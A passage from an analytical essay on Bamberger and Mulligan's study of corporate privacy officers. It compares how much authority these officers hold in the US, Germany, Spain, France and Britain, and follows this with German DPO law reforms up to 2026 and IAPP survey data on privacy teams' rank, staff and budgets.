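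Most interviews took place in person and lasted 90 to 135 minutes. Bamberger and Mulligan asked how the company defined privacy, how it put that definition into practice, and which pressures inside and outside the firm had shaped both. They also collected organisation charts, process documents and training materials, and spoke to managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies. They began interviewing in 2008, and the Future of Privacy Forum published a summary of the American findings in its *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* in September 2010. The officers were therefore describing the FTC before its orders against Google and Facebook.

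Bamberger and Mulligan chose their sample to learn what the acknowledged leaders did, because other companies look to those leaders when deciding what counts as good practice. They also expected large, prominent companies to notice changes in regulation and public opinion early. They said they had not designed the sample to represent firms in general.

### Beyond the statutes

The officers treated privacy statutes as a minimum. They could name the laws that applied to them, but said these laws had a limited effect on what their companies did. In some areas, no law applied. In others, a company could comply fully with the rules on notice and consent and still not know whether it should reuse data it had collected for another purpose.

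Networked devices made this problem worse. When a device sends data to a company, the transfer alone may reveal that the device's owner has a certain account, needs a particular medical treatment or is in a particular place. Even if the company has fully described its practices to the owner and complied with every applicable law, the privacy officer still has to work out what the company should do with the information. Officers also complained that procedural rules made colleagues see them as people who always say no. A company could keep redesigning its consent forms without anyone knowing what would make one better than another.

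Every officer said their company tried to meet its customers' expectations. They spoke of integrity and responsibility, and one said privacy "equates to trust". Several companies had written internal rules, which the officers called "company law", to treat people consistently in countries with different statutes. These rules reflected each company's values as well as its legal duties, and the officers revised them as technology and expectations changed.

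The officers also described privacy as managing risk, which meant avoiding a breach of customers' expectations while pursuing the company's business goals. Managing risk and respecting expectations can conflict. Customers who gave a company their phone locations to get driving directions would probably object if it sold the locations to advertisers, but the sale carries little risk if they are unlikely to find out. An officer who argues only from risk then has a weak case against the sale, unless a regulator, a reporter or a disgruntled employee might expose it.

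### "You tell us what that means"

The officers were senior managers, and many belonged to the small group of executives around the chief executive. They said the vagueness of American privacy law made their companies rely on their expertise and gave the officers room to set their own agenda. One recalled that superiors wanted a wonderful privacy programme but had no clear idea of what it should contain, and said, "you tell us what that means."

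A middle manager in Smith's study, who had a much weaker position in the company, had described the same uncertainty by saying "we just try something." By the time Bamberger and Mulligan conducted their interviews, the person who had to work out the answer was senior enough to present it to the board.

An executive who asks a privacy officer to define a good programme may be delegating the problem out of respect, or because it does not interest them. The request does not show what happened when the officer's definition ruled out something the sales department wanted.

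The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including government officials, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. They said they needed these contacts to keep company policy in line with changing views about privacy. One said that nobody outside the profession understood the subject well enough to approve $500,000 for research on asking customers to opt in. Officers could instead learn from better-funded programmes at companies such as Microsoft and Procter & Gamble. Companies were willing to share this knowledge because they did not compete on privacy, and one officer thought that protecting personal information was worth more to an industry than to any single company.

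### The go-between

Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that an effective officer acts as a go-between for the company and its critics. The officer hears an objection from a campaigner or regulator, works out which product it concerns, and explains it to colleagues in terms of customers, costs and design. They told Solove that being partly outside the company makes such a privacy "mole" more independent and more important.

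*What is a Chief Privacy Officer?*, based on separate interviews at three large firms, supports part of this description. It sorts the job into roles taken from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, including liaison, monitor and manager of conflicts, but also spokesperson and figurehead. An officer in those last two roles represents the company to its critics, so spending half the working week with critics could influence either side.

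### Three hundred helpers

The officers tried to make privacy part of systems that managers already used. They added it to the company-wide list of risks and to internal audits, some of which went to the board. A privacy warning could then appear in the same software that tracked a product's cost, performance and production problems. Sharing these systems saved money, and a manager who ignored a privacy warning was now ignoring the company's normal procedure.

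The officers also wanted the heads of business units to be responsible for results. Privacy specialists and managers from the units wrote the policies together, which made it harder for the managers to disown the policies later. One officer described the privacy team's job as "enabling the compliance of the business" and said the company would send auditors to a unit if the team heard bad reports about it.

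Most people who did the daily privacy work belonged to the business units. One company had 20 employees who worked only on privacy and directed 300 others in its units. A second had 30 to 40 full-time employees and 400 who worked on privacy part-time, and a third had about 18 full-time privacy managers, not counting lawyers. The junior staff in the units mostly spotted problems and passed them on. More senior specialists wrote policies for their part of the business and helped design products.

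Some companies organized these networks by giving each unit a privacy lead who reported to the CPO, while others assigned specialists to subjects or regions and had them report to other executives. One company let product managers do much of the work themselves, using an assessment tool whose questions depended on their earlier answers. Other companies used such tools mainly to find cases that an expert should review. All the officers agreed that someone with privacy training had to be present at the start of a project.

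These companies were far from typical. In the *2010 Global Privacy Leader's Salary Survey*, 56 percent of respondents oversaw between one and five employees, 21 percent had no staff, and about 6 percent had departments of more than ten. All three companies with published figures would have been in that top 6 percent, even without counting the hundreds of people in their business units.

### From open-ended enforcement to authority

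Bamberger and Mulligan traced the officers' authority to several changes outside their companies. The FTC's open-ended enforcement made companies less sure what would satisfy the agency, campaigners pressed their concerns at its workshops, and state breach laws brought security lapses to boards' attention.

Executives needed someone who could predict what outsiders would object to next. Privacy officers could do this partly because they learned through their professional network what had happened elsewhere. Because they were useful, they gained rank and discretion, which they used to place trained staff throughout the company.

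In the summary that the Future of Privacy Forum published, Bamberger and Mulligan described privacy officers as "empowered by external threats". They warned that more rule-bound regulation from Congress "might diminish the need for corporations to rely on high-level internal advocates". They wanted reformers to preserve the FTC's flexibility and the officers' position, though they did not oppose new rights for individuals.

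Later events do not clearly support this warning. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reported that companies were creating fewer top-level posts devoted only to privacy, after nearly 20 years of wanting CPOs to help them comply with new statutes. Specific laws evidently increased demand for these officers during that period, though not necessarily their influence.

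The history also makes it hard to tell how much of the officers' authority came from vague regulation. Smith had blamed ambiguous law for companies' neglect of privacy and wanted new regulation to reduce the ambiguity. Bamberger and Mulligan also blamed lax enforcement. Enforcement, breach publicity and the privacy profession all grew between the two studies, and any of them might have strengthened privacy officers even if the law had been clear.

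The sample partly tests whether vague law is the main source of privacy officers' authority. If it were, officers in industries with specific privacy statutes should describe having less authority than the others. Some of the nine companies worked under such statutes and others did not, yet Bamberger and Mulligan found the officers' accounts "strikingly uniform". Officers in the more closely regulated industries may have gained their authority from the many questions that their statutes left open. But the specialists had nominated all these officers as leaders, and an officer whom detailed law had reduced to filling in forms would probably not have been nominated.

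### What nine leaders can show

Section 5 applied to most large American companies, including many with weak privacy programmes. If vague law, campaigners and bad publicity gave the nine officers their authority, those pressures should have had some effect at the other companies too. Interviews with officers whose executives ignored them could have shown whether they faced weaker outside pressure, or the same pressure under a less interested chief executive. Without that comparison, the interviews cannot rule out that the nine officers had authority simply because their companies were rich, well run or recently embarrassed.

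Bamberger and Mulligan defend their method by saying that they were looking for practices that leading firms had adopted and others were likely to follow. Asking specialists to nominate leaders was sensible for that purpose, because a random sample of companies in 2008 would have included many with little to describe. The method is much weaker for finding out what caused those practices, because every company in the sample had already succeeded by the nominators' standards. Those standards also depended on reputation, which an officer who spends half the week meeting other privacy specialists has many chances to build.

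The officers were also describing their own importance, and few people tell an interviewer that their employer ignores them. Bamberger and Mulligan checked the interviews against company documents and the history of regulation, and spoke to other employees. But an organisation chart showing that 20 specialists directed 300 colleagues is not evidence that any of them changed a product.

The nine officers' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same explanation independently, because they belonged to the same associations, borrowed from the same admired programmes and, by their own account, shared information freely. They may have agreed because they had all seen the same thing happen, or because they had worked out together how to explain their jobs.

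Privacy officers liked the explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum, directed by DoubleClick's former CPO, Jules Polonetsky, selected the first article as one of its best papers for policymakers. Privacy officers, academics and campaigners sat on the board that reviewed the submissions, and the sponsors included Microsoft and Procter & Gamble. In 2016 the privacy officers' own association, the IAPP, gave Bamberger and Mulligan a leadership award (*Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, 2016). Praise from people whose jobs the research defends is not independent confirmation of the findings, though the findings may still be right.

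Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledged that they had not designed the research to measure how well any company or country protected privacy, and this is its largest gap. They relied instead on studies of organisations, which suggest that companies take a secondary goal more seriously when specialists join decisions early and managers answer for the results. That is a reason to expect better protection from the nine companies, but it does not show how much data they collected, how long they kept it or whether they sold it.

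Bamberger and Mulligan came closest to showing an outcome in an example they gave Solove. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Members of Congress berated the company's leaders, and campaigners condemned them. Several years later Yahoo went to a secret American court to fight the National Security Agency's demands for customer data. Bamberger and Mulligan said that the written law had not changed in the meantime, but that Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and money and started a human rights programme.

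Yahoo changed its behaviour, which an organisation chart alone could not show. But the scandal might have persuaded its executives to resist the next government demand even without new staff. The two demands also came from different governments under different laws, and neither concerned Yahoo's use of customer data for its own profit. The example is better evidence that outside criticism can change a company than that vague regulation gives its privacy officer power.

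Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews in Europe offer a better comparison for the claim about vagueness than the American interviews alone, because the officers in Europe worked under different kinds of regulation.

### The cost of joining the argument at the top

Bamberger and Mulligan warned in *The Modern Privacy Function* that bringing privacy into top executives' deliberations can damage the daily work of protecting it. Once a privacy officer argues about strategy, colleagues see privacy as a political question with winners and losers, and as a threat to profits. They may then stop inviting the privacy staff to early design meetings, where a small change could prevent a problem.

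The detailed evidence for this warning came from privacy officers in American federal agencies. Their work included privacy impact assessments, written reviews of what a new project will do with people's information. To do one properly, they had to work with lawyers, programme managers and engineers while the project was taking shape. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one of them said. They wanted enough independence to object to a project, but they also needed colleagues to trust them enough to tell them about it while an objection could still make a difference.

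Companies do not answer to politicians the way agencies do, but the same conflict could easily arise in them. An officer who blocks one profitable product may not be told about the next one until after its launch. Mulligan and Bamberger's solution was to divide the work between a senior officer, who would speak for privacy in arguments over strategy, and employees with privacy training, who would work inside the business units as trusted members of the team. They thought that regulation could encourage this arrangement, but that a law requiring companies to appoint a CPO was unlikely to produce it on its own.

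This division of work protects the business units' trust, but it leaves much of the daily work to people who depend on those units. In the company with 300 such helpers, an employee who notices that a new feature records more locations than it needs may have to raise this with the manager who decides on promotions. The CPO's standing with the board helps only if the employee expects the CPO's support.

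## The comparison of Germany, Spain, France and Britain

Between 2010 and 2012, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in Germany, Spain and France, using the same method as in the United States. They also spoke to regulators and outside lawyers.

By 2013 Bamberger and Mulligan had conducted more than 60 interviews on both sides of the Atlantic, and the total reached almost a hundred once they added Britain for their book, *Privacy on the Ground*. The 2013 article gives no count for each country, but the groups were small. It lists seven job titles for the Spanish officers, and Bamberger and Mulligan considered the Spanish sample too small to generalise from.

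Because the researchers interviewed acknowledged leaders, they compared the top of the profession in each country. A country could have a dozen powerful officers and thousands of companies with none. The researchers also thanked the IAPP and other professional groups for their help in Europe. Officers in every country praised such groups as the place where they learned good practice, but this is less surprising if the researchers found some of them through those groups.

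### Germany

German law had required companies to appoint a DPO since the 1970s. At the time of the interviews, the duty covered any company with more than nine employees who processed personal data by computer. The law gave the officer much the same independence and access to management as the GDPR later did. A company that appointed no DPO, or an unqualified one, risked a fine of €50,000.

The officers Bamberger and Mulligan met ranked from vice president to senior executive, and all of them dealt regularly with the board. One personally gave each board member an hour's training. Between four and 17 people reported directly to each officer, and up to 300 others worked on privacy inside the business units. One officer, who had once worked alone at headquarters, recalled writing 15 policies and guidelines in a single day that had no effect because nobody was there to put them into practice.

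Some officers tied their demands to procedures that managers could not avoid. At one company, a software project received funding only after the privacy staff approved it. This is better evidence of authority than regular meetings with the board, because the staff could stop a project by withholding approval. But the law made the DPO an adviser, and another officer acknowledged that the business was "relatively free" to decide against the privacy office's recommendations.

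The regulators also mostly advised. One officer met the main authority every six weeks to two months to discuss projects and policy. The authority would say whether it was comfortable with a plan but not formally approve it, because the law did not provide for approval. Officers found these meetings useful in disputes with their own colleagues. One brought managers who had refused to listen to the privacy office, so that they would hear the same advice from the regulator.

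Thirteen of the officers, mostly from very large German companies, also consulted each other, meeting about every six months and talking informally in between. One officer explained that a regulator might ask for too much, so it was safer to agree on a position with other companies first. If something went wrong, the company could then point out that everyone else did the same. This resembles the process Edelman described, in which regulated firms come to define their own legal duties. The law's gaps gave these officers valuable work, which included limiting what the law would require.

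Works councils, the elected employee bodies in German firms, gave privacy officers there an ally that American officers lacked. A company has to negotiate with its council before introducing a system that can monitor staff, and a French officer told the researchers that a German council could block such a system. Employees also have representatives on the boards of large German companies. News of a breach therefore reached people with legal power inside the company and a personal interest in how it handled data.

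Bamberger and Mulligan treat the councils as the German equivalent of American privacy campaigners. The comparison works best for employees' data, because the works council has no similar veto if a company wants to sell its customers' phone locations to advertisers. The councils may have raised the DPO's general standing, but most of the officers' examples concerned the workplace.

One officer did describe an argument about customers. The company was writing worldwide privacy rules and had to decide whether to cover only European data, which was all the law required. Some board members thought doing more would harm the business. The chief executive asked how the company could explain to someone in Nigeria why it took their data less seriously than an Austrian's. The officer remembered this as the first time the company had discussed privacy as a matter of values, although the decisive question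 came from the chief executive.

The officers said the DPO had acquired this much power only recently. For decades, many companies had met the duty grudgingly or ignored it. One officer estimated that more than half of companies still had no DPO, because the authorities rarely checked and the fine was small. Others hired an outside DPO, whom they could drop more easily than an employee. One privacy officer based outside Germany tried to contact their company's German DPO and discovered that the company had outsourced the job to someone whose name the officer did not know.

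According to the officers, higher fines, breach notification laws and bad publicity had changed executives' minds, especially at companies that had been through a scandal. In their later summary of the research, Mulligan and Bamberger concluded that the law had been enough to create the office but not to make it powerful. The duty to appoint a DPO was old, but in 2009, a year before the European interviews began, Germany amended the same act to protect DPOs against dismissal, raise the fines and require companies to report certain breaches. Some of the officers' new power may therefore have come from the statute.

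### Spain

Spain had one of the toughest privacy laws in Europe, and its regulator enforced it. The Spanish Data Protection Agency could fine a company up to about €600,000, and it published its sanctions. But this threat of punishment was not enough to give Spanish privacy officers much authority. They had lower rank and smaller staffs than the German officers, and most had little contact with the board. Most were lawyers, and many worked on privacy only part of the time.

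They generally agreed that their job was to comply with the law and that nobody could do so fully. One said the rules contained a "diabolic" provision on software security, and challenged people at training sessions to name a single Spanish company that obeyed it. Another kept a dashboard that compared the company's business processes with the articles of the data protection law. It showed 82 percent compliance, which the officer thought was good against a benchmark, and the officer regarded the other 18 percent as a risk the company was taking.

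A score like this can help a company track a long list of duties. It is much less useful for deciding which duties matter, because the missing 18 percent could be late registrations or medical records that anyone in the building can open. An officer whose work produces such a score can tell the board how much of the law the company has covered, but has little occasion to discuss whether a new product treats people fairly.

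The officers also found enforcement hard to predict. One said that a company with ten million customers would always receive complaints, and that investigators then typically found something wrong. Such companies budget for fines as they would for a tax. In the economic model of uncertain standards, a firm takes more care only if this makes punishment less likely. A company that expects a fine whatever it does has little reason to improve, or to listen to an officer who recommends improvements.

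In Spain, consumer groups and unions put pressure on companies by bringing complaints to the agency, but the officers did not respect this pressure and often saw the complaints as tactics in disputes about service, compensation or employment. The officers worked for the companies under complaint, so they were hardly neutral judges of the complainants' motives. Still, they described groups that could start an investigation but had no forum for discussing good practice with companies. The agency did not hold anything like the FTC's public workshops.

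Publicity got executives' attention. One officer got the job because a complaint had alarmed the chief executive, who said he would have pressed a button to make the whole problem disappear if he could. The officer kept the job by training the board in data protection, and so gained influence from what began as an effort to get rid of a single case.

Two officers at technology companies had gone further than the rest, and both attributed this partly to American influence. At one company, the chief executive had chosen the title of chief privacy officer and put the officer on the senior management team. An officer in the same sector said the company had to reopen a finished product in 2007 to make it comply with the law, and that the officer then persuaded the research department to consult the privacy office at the start. These companies were subject to the same detailed rules as other Spanish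 firms, so their leaders' attitudes must explain at least part of the difference.

### Data security in Germany and Spain

One privacy officer interviewed, who dealt with customers in Germany and Spain, said that German law covered data security in an appendix of about ten bullet points, while the Spanish rules were much more detailed. Yet German customers asked far more about security. They wanted to know what the company actually did, and the discussions were long and thorough. Spanish customers typically wanted a promise that the company would comply with the law, and did not want to see its security document.

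Suppose a hospital hires a company to store its patients' records. If the law says only that the company must control access, the hospital has to ask who can open the records and how anyone would notice an intruder. If the law contains a long list of measures for medical data, the hospital can add a contract clause saying the company will carry them out. If the records leak, the hospital can point to that clause. The longer list may well describe better security, but it gives the hospital less reason to check whether the company provides it.

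Another officer in Spain told a similar story about cloud computing. European law restricted the transfer of personal data outside Europe, so the company's business side considered the matter settled once the data centre was in Europe. But engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still access the system. The officer thought the company had chosen this solution because it was easy to explain as compliance, even though it was inefficient and protected privacy less well.

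These accounts support Bamberger and Mulligan's complaint that people can mistake a requirement for its purpose. In the editing experiment described earlier, specific instructions produced better work. Both findings can be right, because the editors had to do the work themselves and could not ask a supplier to promise that it was done.

The accounts are weaker evidence that the short appendix made the German customers curious. They come from two people, and the German customers may have asked better questions because they employed DPOs who knew what to ask. German law also gave them a direct reason to ask, because since 2009 it had required a company to check that a contractor's security measures were in place before the work began, and regularly afterwards. This duty is specific enough to put on a checklist, and a customer who took it seriously would have asked about security however long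 the appendix was.

### France

The French system dates from 1978, after a government plan for a central database of personal information caused a national outcry. Parliament created a regulator, the CNIL, to keep an inventory of databases and make sure that people could see and correct their data. Depending on the kind of data, a company had to notify the CNIL or obtain its authorisation. The CNIL issued detailed rules for common situations, which by one estimate covered about 80 percent of French data processing.

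Some officers liked this arrangement because they could ask the CNIL a question and get a clear answer. Others found the detail unworkable. One complained that the CNIL wanted to list the permitted data item by item, starting with surname, first name and gender. A company that held an item missing from the list broke the rules, even when nobody had a reason to object. The officer would have preferred broader categories, such as information that identifies a person.

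The leading French officers had much less authority than the leading German ones. More than half worked on privacy part-time, some for only 15 or 20 percent of their hours. Few had more than one or two full-time privacy staff in France. More than a third of the companies had only very recently made someone responsible for privacy across the whole firm, or had not yet done so. One officer recalled starting the job "alone in the desert", with no clients, no boss and no colleagues who cared.

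Campaigners, consumer groups and unions put little pressure on these companies. French workers also had councils, but an officer explained that employers generally had to inform them without having to follow their opinion. Since 2004, companies had been able to reduce their notifications to the regulator by appointing a data protection correspondent, the French version of the DPO. The correspondent lacked the German officer's job protection, and several officers doubted that a correspondent would ever report an employer to the CNIL.

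By the time of the interviews, this was beginning to change. A 2011 law allowed the CNIL to publicise its inspections and the resulting sanctions, and the agency reported a 50 percent increase in surprise inspections and audits in 2012. It had inspected 60 percent of the companies in the study within the previous few years. Several officers mentioned its 2010 ruling against Acadomia, a private tutoring company, which newspapers had covered widely. One warned the chief executive about the risk of similar publicity, and the chief executive agreed to pay for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the fields where employees typed comments.

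That company changed how it handled data while the French rules were still detailed. But at the same time, the CNIL was replacing some notifications with simpler rules and checking compliance afterwards, so France was becoming less of a checklist regime. The officers gave most of the credit to inspections and publicity. One newly appointed correspondent also stressed the job's legal independence, and said the company corrected problems within a month of a formal alert, which the correspondent issued two or three times a year.

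### Britain

Britain does not fit well with the view that open-ended regulation produces powerful privacy officers. Bamberger and Mulligan cite the legal scholar Francesca Bignami, who groups Britain with Germany as a country that relied on self-regulation more than other parts of the European Union. The British regulator also favoured guidance, and in December 2007 it published the first European handbook on privacy impact assessments. But in the five-country comparison, American and German officers had more power than British ones, which suggests that leaving firms room to judge is not enough.

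One of the officers interviewed in Spain suggested that large British companies spent heavily on specialised law firms instead of having a specialist on their own staff. The officer had seen this in Germany too. A company that is unsure what the law requires may therefore need an expert without needing a powerful employee.

Britain also had no law requiring companies to appoint a DPO and no works councils that could hold up a monitoring system, both of which German officers relied on. Until April 2010, its regulator could not fine companies for serious breaches of the data protection principles. Any of these differences could explain why British officers had less power.

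### Rival explanations

The table shows the conditions in each country around the time of the interviews. "Partly" and "growing" are judgements, and someone who knows one of these countries well might change an entry.

| Possible cause | United States | Germany | Spain | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law left much to firms' judgment | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Public enforcement or breach publicity | Yes | Growing | Yes | Growing | Growing |
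| Organised groups pressed firms | Campaigners | Works councils and unions | Consumer groups and unions | Rarely | Campaigners |
| Law required and protected a privacy officer | No | Yes | No | Optional, with weaker protection | No |
| **Authority of leading officers** | **High** | **High, recently** | **Low in most firms** | **Low but rising** | **Below the United States and Germany** |

Comparing the five countries rules out some simple explanations for privacy officers' authority. Heavy fines and groups that complain to the regulator are not enough by themselves, because Spain had both without powerful officers. A long history of privacy law is not enough either, since the French act is almost as old as the German one. National memory cannot account for the difference between France and Germany, because officers in both countries traced their country's concern for privacy to the Nazis'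 use of personal records. The American cases show that a company can have a powerful officer without a legal duty to appoint one or a works council to support the officer.

It is harder to say whether vague law made the difference. The argument that it did depends on treating German law as ambiguous. One German officer agreed with Bamberger and Mulligan that the law did not contain all the answers. But the German officers called the law their starting point and spent more of their time on compliance than the Americans did. If German law counts as detailed, then Germany had strong officers without vague law, and its protected DPOs and works councils become the obvious reasons it differed from Spain and France.

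Spain also complicates the claim that uncertainty helps privacy officers. Spanish officers described rules so dense, and complaints so erratic, that they could not tell when a fine would arrive. Their companies faced a good deal of uncertainty, but an expert could not reduce it by understanding customers or talking to the regulator. The claim may hold only when an officer's judgment can lower the company's risk.

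The German officers said that their companies could comply with the law, whereas the Spanish and French officers often said that nobody could. A French officer who knew all the other countries thought the Germans were more confident partly because they meant something different by compliance. For them it meant running a good programme, much as it did for American companies, while in the other countries it meant satisfying the formal requirements. A programme can deal with problems that a list of requirements would miss, but it can also be what Edelman would call a symbolic structure, and the interviews don't show which of the two a company had.

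Adding more countries to the table would help only slowly. Even if each of its four possible causes were either present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and five countries can cover at most five of these. For example, no country in the study had a clearly vague law and a protected officer but no organised pressure. The countries also differed in ways that the table omits, such as how their companies usually treat regulators.

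Differences within a country are more informative, because the law stays the same. In Germany, one company gave its DPO a say over software budgets while another outsourced the post to a stranger. Spanish technology companies with American connections gave their officers more influence than other Spanish companies did. Both comparisons suggest that an officer's influence depends on executives' attitudes, which the law may affect but does not determine. The rise of the French officers suggests that publicity also matters, and all three cases can be explained without vague law.

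Bamberger and Mulligan described their lessons from Europe as tentative, and argued that different combinations of conditions could produce similar privacy officers. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that legal ambiguity was responsible. In both the United States and Germany, executives feared exposure, somebody outside management kept asking about privacy, and completing the paperwork was not enough. The law's vagueness helped create these conditions in the United States, while the officers' legal independence and the works councils may have had much the same effect in Germany.

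### Germany's duty to appoint an officer in 2026

Germany kept its own rule on DPOs when the GDPR took effect, but has since narrowed it. Robin Data's *Adaptation of data protection* describes the 2019 reform that raised the general threshold to 20 employees. The English text in DATUREX's *§ 38 BDSG* requires a DPO if at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. A smaller company needs one if its work is risky enough to require a formal impact assessment, or if it processes personal data commercially for purposes such as market research. A guide by ILN, a network of law firms, describes this as stricter than the rules in most EU member states.

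Politicians have repeatedly tried to remove the duty. In March 2024, parliamentary committees recommended repealing it, according to DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024). In its *German Proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025), the Federal Government went beyond the DPO and asked the European Union to exempt small businesses with low-risk data from at least some of the GDPR's requirements. In July 2026, Dachwitz reported in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that the governing coalition planned blanket exemptions for small and medium-sized companies, which make up about 99 percent of German firms.

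The latest attempt is the most direct. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a December post on the privacy blog de lege data, reported that the interior ministry was striking out the duty to appoint a DPO and keeping quiet about the consequences. A ministry cannot repeal a statute, so companies must still comply until parliament changes the law. Even after a repeal, the GDPR would still require some companies to appoint a DPO, but far fewer than now.

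Germany's data protection authorities oppose abolishing company DPOs, according to Inside Privacy's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers*. The officers' professional association, the BvD, wants any reform to depend on the risk of the processing, not the size of the company, as Mittelstand Cafe's *BvD* (2026) reported in October. The association's members have jobs at stake, but the argument has some merit, because a small company that trades in location data can do more harm than a large manufacturer that holds little personal data beyond payroll records.

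The government also wants to move the supervision of companies from the states to the federal data protection commissioner. The cabinet adopted an outline of the plan on 2 December 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*). The 16 state authorities do not always interpret the GDPR in the same way, so a single regulator could make the law more predictable. The state regulators criticised the plan in *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026). Privacy officers who used frequent meetings with a nearby authority to persuade their colleagues might find a distant federal office less useful.

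If parliament abolishes the national duty to employ a DPO, companies' responses will be better evidence than the interviews of how much the DPO's legal position matters. A large manufacturer that holds little sensitive data would no longer have to employ a DPO, but its works council would keep its rights and the GDPR's open-ended duties would still apply. If such companies kept their officers and still followed their advice, the statute would look less important than the German interviews suggest. If they moved the work to a junior lawyer or an outside firm, it would be hard to argue that the law's vagueness had given those officers their authority.

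## Surveys of privacy staff on rank, resources and independence

The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study described their jobs before the GDPR and most American state privacy laws existed. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws rose from one in 2018 to 19 in 2024, according to Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024). The GDPR's central duty is still open-ended, but many of the new duties, such as answering a customer who asks for a copy of their data, are specific enough to hand to a junior employee. If detailed law lets companies manage without expert judgment, privacy officers should have lost rank or resources during these years.

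### Rank, staff and budgets since 2011

The officers' association, the IAPP, has surveyed its members for most of this period. In its *2011 Privacy Professional’s Role, Function and Salary Survey*, half of the in-house staff said that their top privacy leader reported to the chief executive or to one of the chief executive's direct reports. Many privacy offices were small. Two or fewer people worked in 39 percent of them, while another 39 percent had six or more employees.

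About 27 percent of respondents gave the title "chief privacy officer or official". The IAPP counted these as the respondents' own titles, but the questionnaire had asked private-sector staff for the title of their organisation's top privacy leader. The most common reason for funding the office was compliance with regulation (97 percent), followed by avoiding data breaches and the notices they require (81 percent). Ordinary members evidently thought their executives were paying for compliance, whereas the nine leading American officers had played down the effect of statutes on their companies. However, "compliance" can include a vague duty such as the one in Section 5.

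In 2015 the IAPP began an annual survey with EY, an accounting firm that also advises companies on privacy. The first results, in IAPP-EY (2015), are the best survey evidence for Bamberger and Mulligan's argument. Industries with few privacy laws of their own, such as software and retail, reported investing more in privacy than banks and hospitals did. Their privacy staff paid more attention to strategy and customers' expectations, while staff at banks and hospitals concentrated on audits, assessments and checks on suppliers. Privacy teams at software companies also had far more influence over product managers and engineers than teams in other industries.

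However, software companies differ from hospitals in their business as well as their regulation. Many make their money from personal data, so a dispute about privacy is often about the main product. IAPP-EY (2018) gave this as one reason companies in the less regulated industries had the largest dedicated privacy teams, with more than 14 full-time employees on average. Another reason was that the GDPR had just forced many of them to build a privacy programme for the first time.

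In a summary of the same survey, IAPP-EY (2018) reported that 44 percent of organisations had given their privacy leader a higher position in response to the GDPR. One would expect the opposite if new legislation simply replaced experts with paperwork. But the GDPR's larger fines could also explain the promotions.

The table compares the 2011 and 2018 results with those of IAPP-EY (2021), IAPP-EY (2022), IAPP-EY (2023) and Kanthasamy and colleagues.

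| Survey | Respondents | Privacy leader in the C-suite | Privacy staff | Mean budget | Median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,052 | 16% | 39% of offices had two or fewer | – | – |
| 2018 | 550 | – | Mean 10, median 2 (full-time) | $1.0 million | – |
| 2021 | – | – | – | $0.87 million | $350,000 |
| 2022 | Over 700 | – | – | $1.80 million | $375,000 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | 11% | Mean 38 (wider definition) | $1.60 million | $375,000 |
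| 2024 | Over 670 | 12% | Mean 12 to 31, depending on region | $1.75 million | $375,000 |

The share of privacy leaders in the C-suite, the group of top executives around the chief executive, was lower in 2023 than in 2011. But 95 percent of the 2011 respondents worked in the United States or Canada, while the later surveys had respondents in more than 40 countries. Rank also means different things in companies of different sizes. In 2023 the privacy leader sat in the C-suite at 28 percent of organisations with fewer than 100 employees, where almost everyone is close to the top, and at 4 percent of those with 25,000 to 80,000 employees.

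Team sizes are even harder to compare. The 2023 average of 38 included cybersecurity staff and "privacy champions" as well as specialists. A year later, no region averaged more than about 31 internal staff, yet respondents said their teams had grown by 5.7 percent over the previous 12 months. The most likely explanation is that different organisations answered. A few very large programmes pull up all these averages, and the typical office was much smaller. In both 2017 and 2018 the median programme had two full-time employees, while the mean rose from 6.8 to 10.

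The reported median budget held steady at $375,000, but this figure appears to be the midpoint of a range from $250,000 to $500,000. If so, the actual median could have fallen from $450,000 to $300,000 without changing the reported one. Mean budgets varied more, falling from $2.1 million in 2017 to $1 million in 2018 as the largest companies finished preparing for the GDPR.

The clearest trend is that more privacy leaders report to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Their share rose from 19 percent in 2019 to 32 percent in 2023, which is consistent with new statutes having made privacy more of a legal specialty. The change may also have left privacy officers with less money. Only 22 percent of respondents whose leader reported to the general counsel thought their budget was sufficient, compared with 43 percent of those whose leader reported to the chief executive. But privacy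 leaders more often report to the chief executive at smaller companies, so the difference may have little to do with the reporting line itself.

The surveys up to 2024 show slower growth but no collapse. Newer figures are worse. ISACA, an association for information security, auditing and privacy specialists, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from nine people in 2024 to eight in 2025 (*63 percent of privacy professionals find their jobs more stressful now*, 2025). The median was five in ISACA (2026), which had more than 1,800 respondents, and half of them expected a smaller budget within a year.

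The IAPP's series has changed subject. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) asked about "digital governance", which includes AI, cybersecurity and online safety. They left privacy teams and budgets for separate publications.

### Who answers the surveys

Respondents are mostly members or subscribers of a professional association, and they still have jobs in privacy. In 2023, 99 percent worked for an organisation with at least one internal privacy post, which is to be expected because the survey is sent to people who work in privacy. A company that abolishes its privacy office drops out of the next survey instead of being counted as having no privacy staff, and the average size of the remaining offices may even rise.

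Only 12.7 percent of the members the IAPP contacted completed the 2011 survey. The IAPP acknowledged that those who did not respond might have differed substantially from those who did. It also did not ask for employers' names, so a company with 50 privacy employees could be counted many times, while a company with one could be counted at most once. These problems make the typical privacy office look larger and better established than it is.

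Respondents were also judging their own work. Almost three quarters of the 2011 group said they could manage all of their organisation's privacy needs, or more. One in seven felt able to run the privacy function of a large multinational in any industry or the privacy practice of a large advisory firm. The IAPP sells them training and certificates and so has an interest in presenting the profession as important, although it also published unflattering results about budgets and understaffing.

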